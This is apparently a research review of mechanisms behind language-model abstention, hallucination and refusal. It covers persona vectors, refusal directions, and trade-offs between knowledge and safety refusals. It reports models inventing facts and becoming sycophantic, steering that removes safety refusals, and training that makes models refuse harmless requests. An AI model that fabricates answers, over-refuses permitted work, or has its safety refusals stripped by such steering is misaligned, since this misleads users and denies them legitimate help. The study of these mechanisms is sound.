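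A defender of the persona selection model could reasonably reply that Kang and colleagues trained a base model for a narrow trivia task, so their examples may not have evoked a full character. Marks and colleagues also hold that fine-tuning refines the network's representation of the assistant, including the assistant's beliefs, and the network could learn that the assistant knows whatever the network can recall. But to portray such a character, the network must still detect when recall will fail, so persona selection depends on a detector. The remaining disagreement is over whether the detector affects the words directly or through a representation of the character.

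Selection also doesn't easily explain why refusals disappeared in the experiment that removed the explicit instruction to decline, because a careful character should stay careful when the prompt changes. But this is a single, poorly documented result.

Marks and colleagues expect that training a model to say "I don't know" when it does know would make the assistant more willing to lie. This prediction could separate the hypotheses. Refusal datasets contain such examples by accident, because researchers sometimes misjudge what a model knows. Under the connection hypothesis, these errors should lead only to needless refusals, whereas under the selection hypothesis they should also make the assistant less honest about other things.

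### A direction for bluffing

If fine-tuning selects a character, the network should represent the difference between a careful speaker and a bluffer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to look for this in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given a description of a trait, a program writes prompts that encourage it and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference in the network's activity between responses that show the trait and responses that do not.

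One of the traits is a propensity to hallucinate. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study of persona vectors, defines it as fabricating facts to appear more knowledgeable, and acting as if one knows the answer when uncertain. Adding the hallucination vector made the models produce invented information, and the vector's activity before a response predicted whether the response would contain any.

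Training also moved models along these vectors. After fine-tuning on mistaken answers to math questions, a model invented facts, flattered users and gave malicious replies. The persona selection model would predict this if such mistakes suggest a generally unreliable character. Anthropic used the vectors to search real conversations for harmful training data, and found that examples of a model answering underspecified questions promoted hallucination.

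This may not apply to ordinary hallucination. The method finds the vector by prompting a model to make things up, so the vector may represent deliberate fabrication. A model that names the wrong birthplace for a little-known player may not represent bluffing at all, and may just continue as it would with a player it knows. A more relevant test would be to subtract the vector and check whether the model declines the questions it cannot answer while still answering the others.

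Persona vectors for other traits exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers described a character called Alex as evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous and had the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the timing varied by trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model.

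Fine-tuning on example responses suppressed only impoliteness. The evil and sycophantic traits declined at the next stage, when the developers trained on preferences between responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training adjusts its strength. They did not study hallucination, so a persona that bluffs may develop differently. Also, successfully steering a chat model with a direction from the base model shows only that the direction still has an effect. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment has the same limit.

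The assistant persona seems to come partly from characters in the pretraining text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes it as a mix of many character types, based on experiments with three large chat models. According to Marks and colleagues, the main direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters also exists in the corresponding base models, where it represents helpful human professionals. Some of these professionals presumably admit when they don't know something, but this evidence does not show how much of the chat model's refusal comes from them.

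### When the character knows less than the network

A character can lack knowledge that the network has. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA, even though the network can explain it. If the assistant's "I don't know" worked the same way, it would reflect the limits of a fictional person's knowledge and might have little to do with what the network had stored.

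The Darwin example comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, in which Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a network represents as true. They used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light, and other false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe trained on plain true and false statements scored the network's activity on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

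The researchers compared light training on 300 question-and-answer pairs in character with a longer process called Open Character Training, which first teaches the model a written description of the character through preferences between responses and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in many other situations. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column for emergent misalignment covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and the other two cover a wider set of falsehoods.

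| Training | Rise in truth score | Falsehood defended when challenged | Falsehood used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the light training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its representation of truth barely changed. A persona trained this way could therefore deny knowing something while the network's information stayed largely intact. Developers could then still use that information to decide when the model should decline. It also means that a convincing "I don't know" is not evidence that the network lacks the fact.

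Deeper training seems to change more than which character the model plays. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and the probe's scores for truths that the character's era had rejected also fell. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the network represents the world. Marks and colleagues use emergent misalignment as a leading example of persona selection, so this result is a problem for the simplest version of their account.

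The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Its score predicted only weakly whether a model would defend a particular statement, with a correlation of 0.21. The study also concerns whether statements are true, not whether a model can recall an answer. An assistant could keep an accurate representation of every fact it has stored and still have a poor signal of which facts it lacks.

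### Teaching the network facts that its character should not know

*To what extent is Qwen3 32B predicting its persona* comes closest to testing the selection hypothesis on knowledge refusals. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B about events after its training data ended, and it declined to answer 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the system prompt. They then taught it about these events by fine-tuning it on invented documents. The refusals should have continued if the model was portraying an assistant with an earlier cutoff, and disappeared if it had declined because the network lacked the facts.

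After training, the model declined 0% of the questions with no system prompt, 2% when the prompt called it Claude, and 5% when the prompt called it Qwen. A longer prompt in the style of Qwen's own gave 6%, and an instruction to role-play as Qwen gave 17%. The character therefore had some influence, but far less than the training on the facts. The 17% may also come from the model following an instruction to play a part, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the model behaves as an ordinary assistant.

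The researchers found a similar pattern with false beliefs. They trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 wrongly believes some fact of biochemistry, such as that a certain enzyme does not need lipoic acid. The model then made the mistake more often when the prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude, but not consistently, and much less when the mistake could harm someone. When they put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model learned what Qwen supposedly believed but did not make the mistake itself. They consider the overall result negative because they had thought the model might plausibly imitate the described character much more closely.

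Another of their measurements weakens the evidence from the refusal test. When they trained the model on a new fact, its confidence also rose on facts they had not taught it, but its accuracy on those facts stayed the same. So some of the refusals may have disappeared because the training made the model more likely to answer any question, as Schulman's argument about unfamiliar training examples would predict. Asking the model about later events missing from the training documents would show how much of the drop in refusals came from knowing the facts.

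## Is "I don't know" produced in the same way as "I can't help with that"?

Knowledge refusals can sound much like safety refusals. If both depend on the same parts of the network, training one will change the other. A model that learns to admit ignorance might start refusing harmless requests, and one that learns to answer more questions might become less safe.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two published methods for making a model's statements more truthful and found that both weakened its safety refusals. They traced the effect to attention heads that contribute both to false statements and to refusals. Because these methods encourage true answers rather than admissions of ignorance, they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of teaching a model to say "I don't know".

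### Training one refusal changes the other

Son and colleagues trained models with CRaFT and FalseReject in different orders, which shows how each kind of training affects the other kind of refusal. FalseReject is a method for safety refusals that also teaches a model to answer harmless requests that look harmful. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and on a set of such harmless requests.

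| Training | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: declined | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge refusals only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety refusals only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 37.9% | 14.2% | 47.9% | 16.0% |

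Knowledge training alone more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests. Safety training alone nearly doubled Llama's refusals of trivia questions, and almost all of the new refusals replaced right answers. Llama refused more often but got no better at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the same training removed more wrong answers than right ones.

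Son and colleagues suggest that training safety refusals first works badly because it suppresses answers so broadly that later knowledge training cannot be selective. But in two of the three model families, knowledge training seems to have undone what the models had learned about harmless requests. Llama declined only 12% of these requests after safety training alone, but 75% after knowledge training followed. In Qwen, the rate rose from 20% to 66%. Safety training seems to have reversed this effect when it came last. Gemma 2 9B doesn't fit this explanation, because it still declined 80% of the harmless requests after safety training alone.

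### How researchers compute a refusal direction

To find out whether the two refusals share machinery, researchers compare directions in the network's activity. The usual method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which compared harmful requests with harmless ones:

r = (average activity on prompts to decline) − (average activity on prompts to answer)

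Researchers usually measure a model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. When the 2024 study added the direction calculated from these measurements to a chat model's activity, the model refused harmless requests too. Cosine similarity measures how similar two such directions are, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

The subtraction cancels only what the two groups of prompts have in common. If one group consists of commands about crime and the other of questions about cooking, the direction will also represent the differences between crime and cooking and between commands and questions. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, therefore used pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. One pair consists of a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, and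 a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. At the same strength, directions from such pairs changed the model's refusals more than directions from unrelated collections of prompts did. The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, because the researchers built the test questions in the same way.

Even a perfect match is ambiguous, because the invented title gives the model a reason to decline and usually makes it decline. The direction therefore reflects both the reason for declining and the act itself.

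### Four prompts on one topic

Son and colleagues extended the matching to both kinds of refusal. Each of their 213 sets contains four prompts with the same topic and form. One set consists of requests for the phone numbers of a fictional character (the knowledge prompt), a private individual (the safety prompt), and the Library of Congress and an apartment building's management office (the controls). The researchers kept a set only if all six models declined the knowledge and safety prompts and answered both controls. They used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each that they trained on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals.

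Son and colleagues computed one direction for each kind of refusal by averaging the difference between each prompt and its control. The overlap between the two directions was large, with a cosine that peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the network. The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine. A cosine of 0.75 gives a component of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or 0.94, and even two unrelated directions would give 0.71.

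Some of the overlap may come from the way the prompts were edited. In the phone-number set, both controls replace an individual with an institution, and the instructions for writing both kinds of control recommended public institutions. The shared direction might therefore partly represent the difference between a person and a public body. However, Son and colleagues found a similar peak of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B using 125 matched sets derived from a different collection, so one set of edits is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

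Son and colleagues also trained classifiers on the network's activity. A classifier trained to separate safety prompts from their controls correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts and their controls. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts and their controls was correct on only 58% to 63% of the safety set, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared component, while knowledge refusals also depend on a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer.

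A simpler explanation is that the knowledge prompts mention fictional or unverifiable things, so a classifier could separate them from their controls just by detecting unfamiliar names. Such a classifier would do very well on knowledge prompts, as these did with about 95% accuracy, but poorly on safety prompts, which mention real targets. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the cues in the prompts more than how the model declines. The extra training, at least, did not cause it, since it was already present in the original chat models.

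The two refusals separated clearly only in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions favoured "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Son and colleagues use the term "commit-then-specify" for this process, in which a general refusal forms before the reason for it.

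The order cannot be quite that simple, because the network must detect a reason to decline before it commits to declining. The late signal may concern how to word that reason. The measurement also depends on the size of the differences in activity. Itai and colleagues found that this size varies greatly between layers, so some of the late separation may reflect larger activity overall.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and values

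Itai and colleagues compared three reasons why Qwen3-4B declines to answer: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. They computed a separate direction for each reason from 64 matched pairs. For example, one ambiguous question asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and its partner specifies the 2006 film. They then added or subtracted each direction while the model answered 128 new pairs of each kind.

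The directions had their main effects in the middle layers. Adding a direction there could make the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting one made it decline less often. In the early layers, the same changes often reduced the output to repetition.

Subtracting the knowledge or values direction also affected both of the other kinds of refusal. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced refusals for missing knowledge but hardly changed those based on values. In one example, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and the model at first could not recall such a character. After they subtracted the values direction, which had been computed from harmful and harmless instructions, the model invented an answer. It named an actress called Emily Lacey, and its written reasoning included a step that supposedly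 verified this.

Yet the knowledge and values directions had a cosine of only 0.19. Random directions in this model typically have cosines within 0.02 of zero, so this small overlap is probably real. Moving the activity 16 units along the values direction, as in the Susie Trenton example, moves it only about 3 units along the knowledge direction. That may be enough, since the matched directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths. Alternatively, the two directions may affect the same mechanism in later layers, which their cosine would not show.

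### Why estimates of the overlap differ

Other researchers have found anything from substantial overlap to almost none. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan reports an average cosine similarity of 0.05 between the safety and knowledge refusal directions across the layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety direction greatly reduced safety refusals but not knowledge refusals, which were at 82% before and 88% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

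In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more overlap in a set of models that included the same version of Llama. They computed a direction for each of three kinds of harmless but unanswerable question: questions about a text that lacks the answer, unsolvable math problems and questions with false premises. They then found the single direction that best fitted all three and compared it with a safety direction.

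| Study | Prompts behind the two directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Matched sets of four on the same topic | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three sets of unanswerable questions; harmful and harmless requests from separate collections | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Matched pairs, but factual questions for knowledge and instructions for values | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Contrasting pairs for each kind | 0.18 at most |

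The overlap was greatest where both kinds of refusal shared a topic and wording. Matching them this way removes irrelevant differences that could hide a common component, but it can also introduce irrelevant similarities. The studies also used different methods to choose layers. A cosine therefore does not measure how much of their mechanism the two refusals share, and the figures do not directly contradict one another.

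Changing the network's activity is a better test of whether one kind of refusal affects the other. Lim and colleagues computed their direction for unanswerable questions entirely from harmless questions, yet subtracting it weakened safety refusals in all three of their main models. When they removed its overlap with the safety direction, the effect shrank substantially in Qwen and Gemma but not detectably in Llama, so the overlap cannot be the only link.

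Aaliyan's result is compatible with this. Removing the safety direction deletes a signal that knowledge refusals may not depend on. Subtracting the direction for unanswerable questions deletes a signal too, but it also pushes the network towards the state it is in when a question has an answer, which could make it more likely to answer any request.

### The act of declining or the reason for it?

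A shared direction could represent the act of declining without representing any reason for it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of declining, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were near zero. Yet strongly adding any one of the directions made the model decline almost all requests, including harmless ones.

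The directions differed mainly in the explanation they produced. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is an AI. Joad and colleagues also found some features common to all 11 kinds and others specific to particular reasons. This fits a general mechanism for declining that several detectors can trigger. However, the directions differed more at moderate strengths, and none of the 11 kinds consists only of cases where the model lacks knowledge.

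A model can deny knowing a fact that it has stored, as an example from Lim and colleagues shows. They asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a question it normally answered. When they added the direction for unanswerable questions, it replied that there was no record of any such person. When they added the safety direction instead, it said that it could not provide information on that. The answer, Cleopatra, was still in the model's weights, but the direction for unanswerable questions had made the model refuse and give a false reason.

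A model can also represent a reason to decline a request and still answer it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined math and coding problems that are impossible by construction. The models' internal signal for impossibility had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 with the safety direction, and the models almost never plainly refused.

Son and colleagues discarded every set of prompts in which a model failed to decline as intended, so their prompts cannot separate a reason to decline from the act of declining. A better test would use questions about unfamiliar subjects that a model sometimes declines and sometimes answers with made-up information. The shared direction represents a reason to decline if it is equally active in both cases, and the act of declining if it is active only when the model declines.

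Such a test should also include real but obscure facts. Both Son and colleagues and Itai and colleagues mostly used invented entities to represent missing knowledge, and they tested models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their results may not extend to questions where the model recognises the name but lacks the fact.

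## Why does a chat model sometimes answer when it does not know?

A chat model may recognise a name, lack the fact that the user wants, and answer anyway. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who is less widely known.

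### A familiar name and a missing fact

In Haiku, the dialogue format promotes refusal by default, and features for known entities and known answers suppress it. Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features that the researchers had found in the Michael Jordan prompt, so the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's did. They partly suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which allowed the model to guess. The guess was sensible, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field.

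To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features in the Karpathy prompt. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. This shows that recognising a name can prevent a refusal. But the researchers tested only one prompt, and, as in the other steering experiments on Haiku, they had to make a strong change. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the model lacked the fact. Karpathy has written many papers, and the model may have stored one of their titles but failed to retrieve it.

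An unfamiliar name doesn't always trigger a refusal either. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on impossible coding requests, including some that mention nonexistent software packages. When a prompt misspelled the name of a real package, models treated the misspelled package as real 14% of the time. They were about seven times more likely to do so when the name was invented but plausible and correctly spelled. This compares only two kinds of prompt, but it suggests that models can mistake an invented name for a real one if it looks ordinary.

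### Errors that rest on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied errors like the one about Karpathy on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They distinguish associated errors, which come from something the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated errors, which do not. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago makes an associated error, because Obama's name often occurs near the city's. A model that gives the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston as Portland makes an unassociated error, because nothing it has learned about Johnston points there. (The paper's example of a correct use of the Chicago association is that Obama studied there. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere, so people make associated errors too.)

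The researchers gave the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later tokens could not draw information from it. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

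JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after the block. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of Chicago from 80% to 5%. If we count all other cities as one alternative, the divergence is 0.33. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of Portland only from 6% to 5%, the divergence is about 0.0002.

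Cheang and colleagues called an error associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
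| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal activity at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Comparing five sampled answers to each question did no better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62. Cheang and colleagues argue from these scores that internal states reflect recall more than truth.

The sorting rule partly explains this result. Blocking the name usually changes the probabilities a lot only if the model strongly favoured some answer beforehand, so the rule tends to pick out confident errors, which are hard to detect from token probability. The researchers acknowledge a similar circularity for attention. As a separate check, they corrupted the activity at the name and at the last token, which affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

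They also fine-tuned Llama to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals as the new targets and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors, but only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So the training did not teach it to tell associated errors from correct answers.

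Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. The model declined 33% of new questions of that kind, and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues argue that associated errors share no pattern in the network's activity, because each depends on its own subject. That is plausible, but they used only 1,000 such errors and one pass through the data, so a larger training set might do better. They also trained base models on four kinds of question about people, and a commercial chat model may have learned finer distinctions.

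### Does popularity cause the error?

If associated errors require knowledge of the subject, they should be more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three popularity groups by Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama's answers for the least and most popular groups.

| | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
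| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Errors are less common in answers about more popular people, and a larger share of them are associated errors. Even for the most popular people, unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones. But if refusal training removed every unassociated error and changed nothing else, 14 of every 66 remaining answers about popular people, or about one in five, would still be wrong.

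These figures are correlations, as is most of the other evidence on popularity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models refused most for the groups of people they recognised least, although some models never refused and wrote confident biographies of everyone. Brzezinka warns that a system that decides whether to answer based on how familiar a subject is will withhold more answers about little-known subjects.

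In questions with two candidate scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. In one setting, a Claude model's error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. Greater fame therefore does not always make a wrong answer more likely. This does not contradict the results for Llama, because Cheang and colleagues measured the popularity of the person in the question, not of the wrong answer.

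The kind of fact may matter as well. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains "Bolo-03459", and one answered Scorpius. A relation is linear if a single formula of the form

object ≈ W × subject + b

approximately converts the network's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. A network could apply such a formula to a subject it has never met, whereas a less regular relation requires information about the particular subject. The study found that linearity predicts invention, but a prediction of this kind does not show that the formula produces the answers.

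### Commitment to an answer

A model may also begin to answer a question even when it carries information that the question is unanswerable. In the ten chat models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than components that favour abstaining. The researchers tested the effect of each group by amplifying it and checking whether the first-token scores then favoured answering or abstaining.

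| Change to the network | Unanswerable questions: favours answering | Answerable questions: favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Answering components amplified up to 3 times | 42% | 21% |
| Abstaining components amplified up to 3 times | 20% | 42% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. Amplifying the answering components far more strongly eliminated nearly all needless abstentions, but even after a thousandfold increase in the abstaining components, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. These results support the view that abstention signals are too weak. That view fits less well with the effect of removing the answering components, which switched 32% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, so these components must do more than push towards an answer.

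Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the components' contributions separately. It judged 81% of questions correctly, 12 percentage points more than the models' own first-token scores did, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two question sets outside its training data, the gain averaged about 7 points. The network therefore contains useful information that is lost when it adds up the contributions.

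Fine-tuning may make the first token more decisive. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin a correct answer. When the answer was St Basil's Cathedral, for example, one model gave "Saint" 24%, "St" 12% and "C" 13%, but the most probable token was "Mos", at 31%. The model therefore started a wrong answer, although the tokens that could begin the correct one had about half of the probability in total.

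In nine fine-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with at least a 20% probability on tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share was higher in larger models. That range overstates how often the models had the answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the reply began with a suitable token and then went wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. The token "Adam" counts towards Smith even if the model was always going to write Levine. The clearer cases, like St Basil's, where the reply began with a different token, made up only 3% to 10% of errors.

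In those clearer cases, the wrong first token had an average probability of about 0.3 in base models of every size. In fine-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. Yeom and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its answers, whether they are right or wrong. They compared finished models and did not vary the fine-tuning itself, so they cannot identify which part of fine-tuning has this effect.

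Once a model has written a wrong token, it may have trouble getting back to a correct answer. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that 27 prompts produced both right and wrong continuations. Copying one layer's activity from a wrong run into a right run of the same prompt led to a wrong answer in 21 of 24 trials. Copying from a right run into a wrong run corrected the answer in only 8 of 24 trials, even at the best of the 28 layers.

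Akarlar takes this asymmetry to mean that a model easily starts giving a wrong answer but is hard to correct once it has. But the model answered these prompts correctly in only 10% of fresh runs, so almost any disturbance of a correct run might have led to a wrong answer. The experiment does not rule this out, because Akarlar ran control tests only for the corrections.

A safety refusal in Haiku is better evidence that a refusal can be delayed. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to combine the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spell. The model wrote "BOMB", started to explain, and declined only when it reached a new sentence. Features for the start of a sentence had combined with features for harmful requests to produce the word "However". When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features and let the attention patterns adjust, the model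 kept explaining. Asking it to leave out punctuation also delayed the refusal. A model that has begun to name a paper may similarly have few places to stop, but nobody seems to have run this test on refusals for lack of knowledge.

### Long answers

A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may know only some of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. An automatic checker found support for 94.5% of the claims in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the word count, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were unsupported, nearly twice the rate in the short version. For 140 subjects other than people, such as viruses, the supported share fell only from 98.1%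 to 96.9%.

One possible reason is that early mistakes lead to later ones. The researchers tested this by changing a fact in the opening sentence of a biography, such as the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having the model continue from there. Support for claims in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and over the rest of the biography it rose slightly. A wrong profession might have had a larger effect, though, because a date of birth affects little else in a biography.

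Zhao and colleagues also found that longer preceding text did not reduce accuracy, and that accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short. They tested the effects of length and planted errors by intervening, but they inferred this explanation from the pattern of results. It fits the rest of the evidence on refusal, since declining a whole question at the first token is easier than continuing to detect, in the middle of a fluent text, when there is nothing reliable to add.

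### Formats that demand an answer

Developers often have models fill in forms for other software to read. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. In the main test, the models were given a social media post with counts of likes and replies, but no text from any reply, and asked how people were reacting. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

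| Model | In prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Because the input and question stayed the same, this is direct evidence that format can cause invention, most clearly in GPT-5.5. Most of the open-weight models also invented a reaction in prose, so the form could not raise their rate much. Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form. Opus also refused in 39 of 53 trials, which is honest but would cause an error in any software waiting for a completed form.

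Usman repeated the test with customer support calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a form's fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation for a free-text field, and instead wrote that no quote was available. It made things up mainly where the form gave it no way to answer honestly. An instruction not to infer people's feelings reduced invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but it had no effect on four of six models when the form required a value.

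In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when models call software tools. When the user's request left out a value that the tool needed, models tended to make one up instead of withholding the call. In both studies the information was missing from the input, so the results don't show how often a required field makes a model invent a fact that it failed to store.

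Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly" and found that asking for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. They suggest that a short reply leaves too little room to explain what is wrong with the question.

The format of a prompt can also make a model more likely to decline. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions with two possible answers on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. Without that option, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls these abstentions a bias rather than an inability. But if the models knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is 0.32. On that assumption, the models knew the answer in about a third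 of the abstentions and would have been guessing in the rest.

### Pressure in the conversation

A user who sounds sure of a false claim can make a model less likely to reject it. Le Jeune and colleagues put the same claims to 17 models in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". The more confident wording significantly reduced the accuracy of ten models, by up to 15%. Only the tone of the prompt changed, so tone alone can affect a model's accuracy. However, the test counts both rejecting a claim and expressing uncertainty as success, so it does not measure refusals separately.

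The effect of pressure depends on its source. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models search results and, in some conversations, an earlier statement of an answer. When the results contained only neutral evidence, a confident earlier statement in the assistant's own turn lowered abstention by 32 percentage points in a Gemma model and 7 points in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A user who insisted on a claim instead raised abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 points in Qwen3.5.

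The insistent user had asked for confirmation, and the experiment counted it as abstention when a model replied that the evidence could not confirm the claim. The experiment also changed the speaker and the wording at the same time. It shows that these conversations changed the models' behaviour, but not that models tend to reject users' claims and accept their own.

Pressing a model harder for an answer does not always make it invent more. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested three image-reading models with questions that had no true answer, worded more and more forcefully. The models invented answers much more often once the prompts became mildly directive, but they sometimes went back to refusing when the prompts were most coercive. This may be because extreme demands resemble the harmful requests that models learn to refuse in safety training.

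### When later fine-tuning erodes refusal

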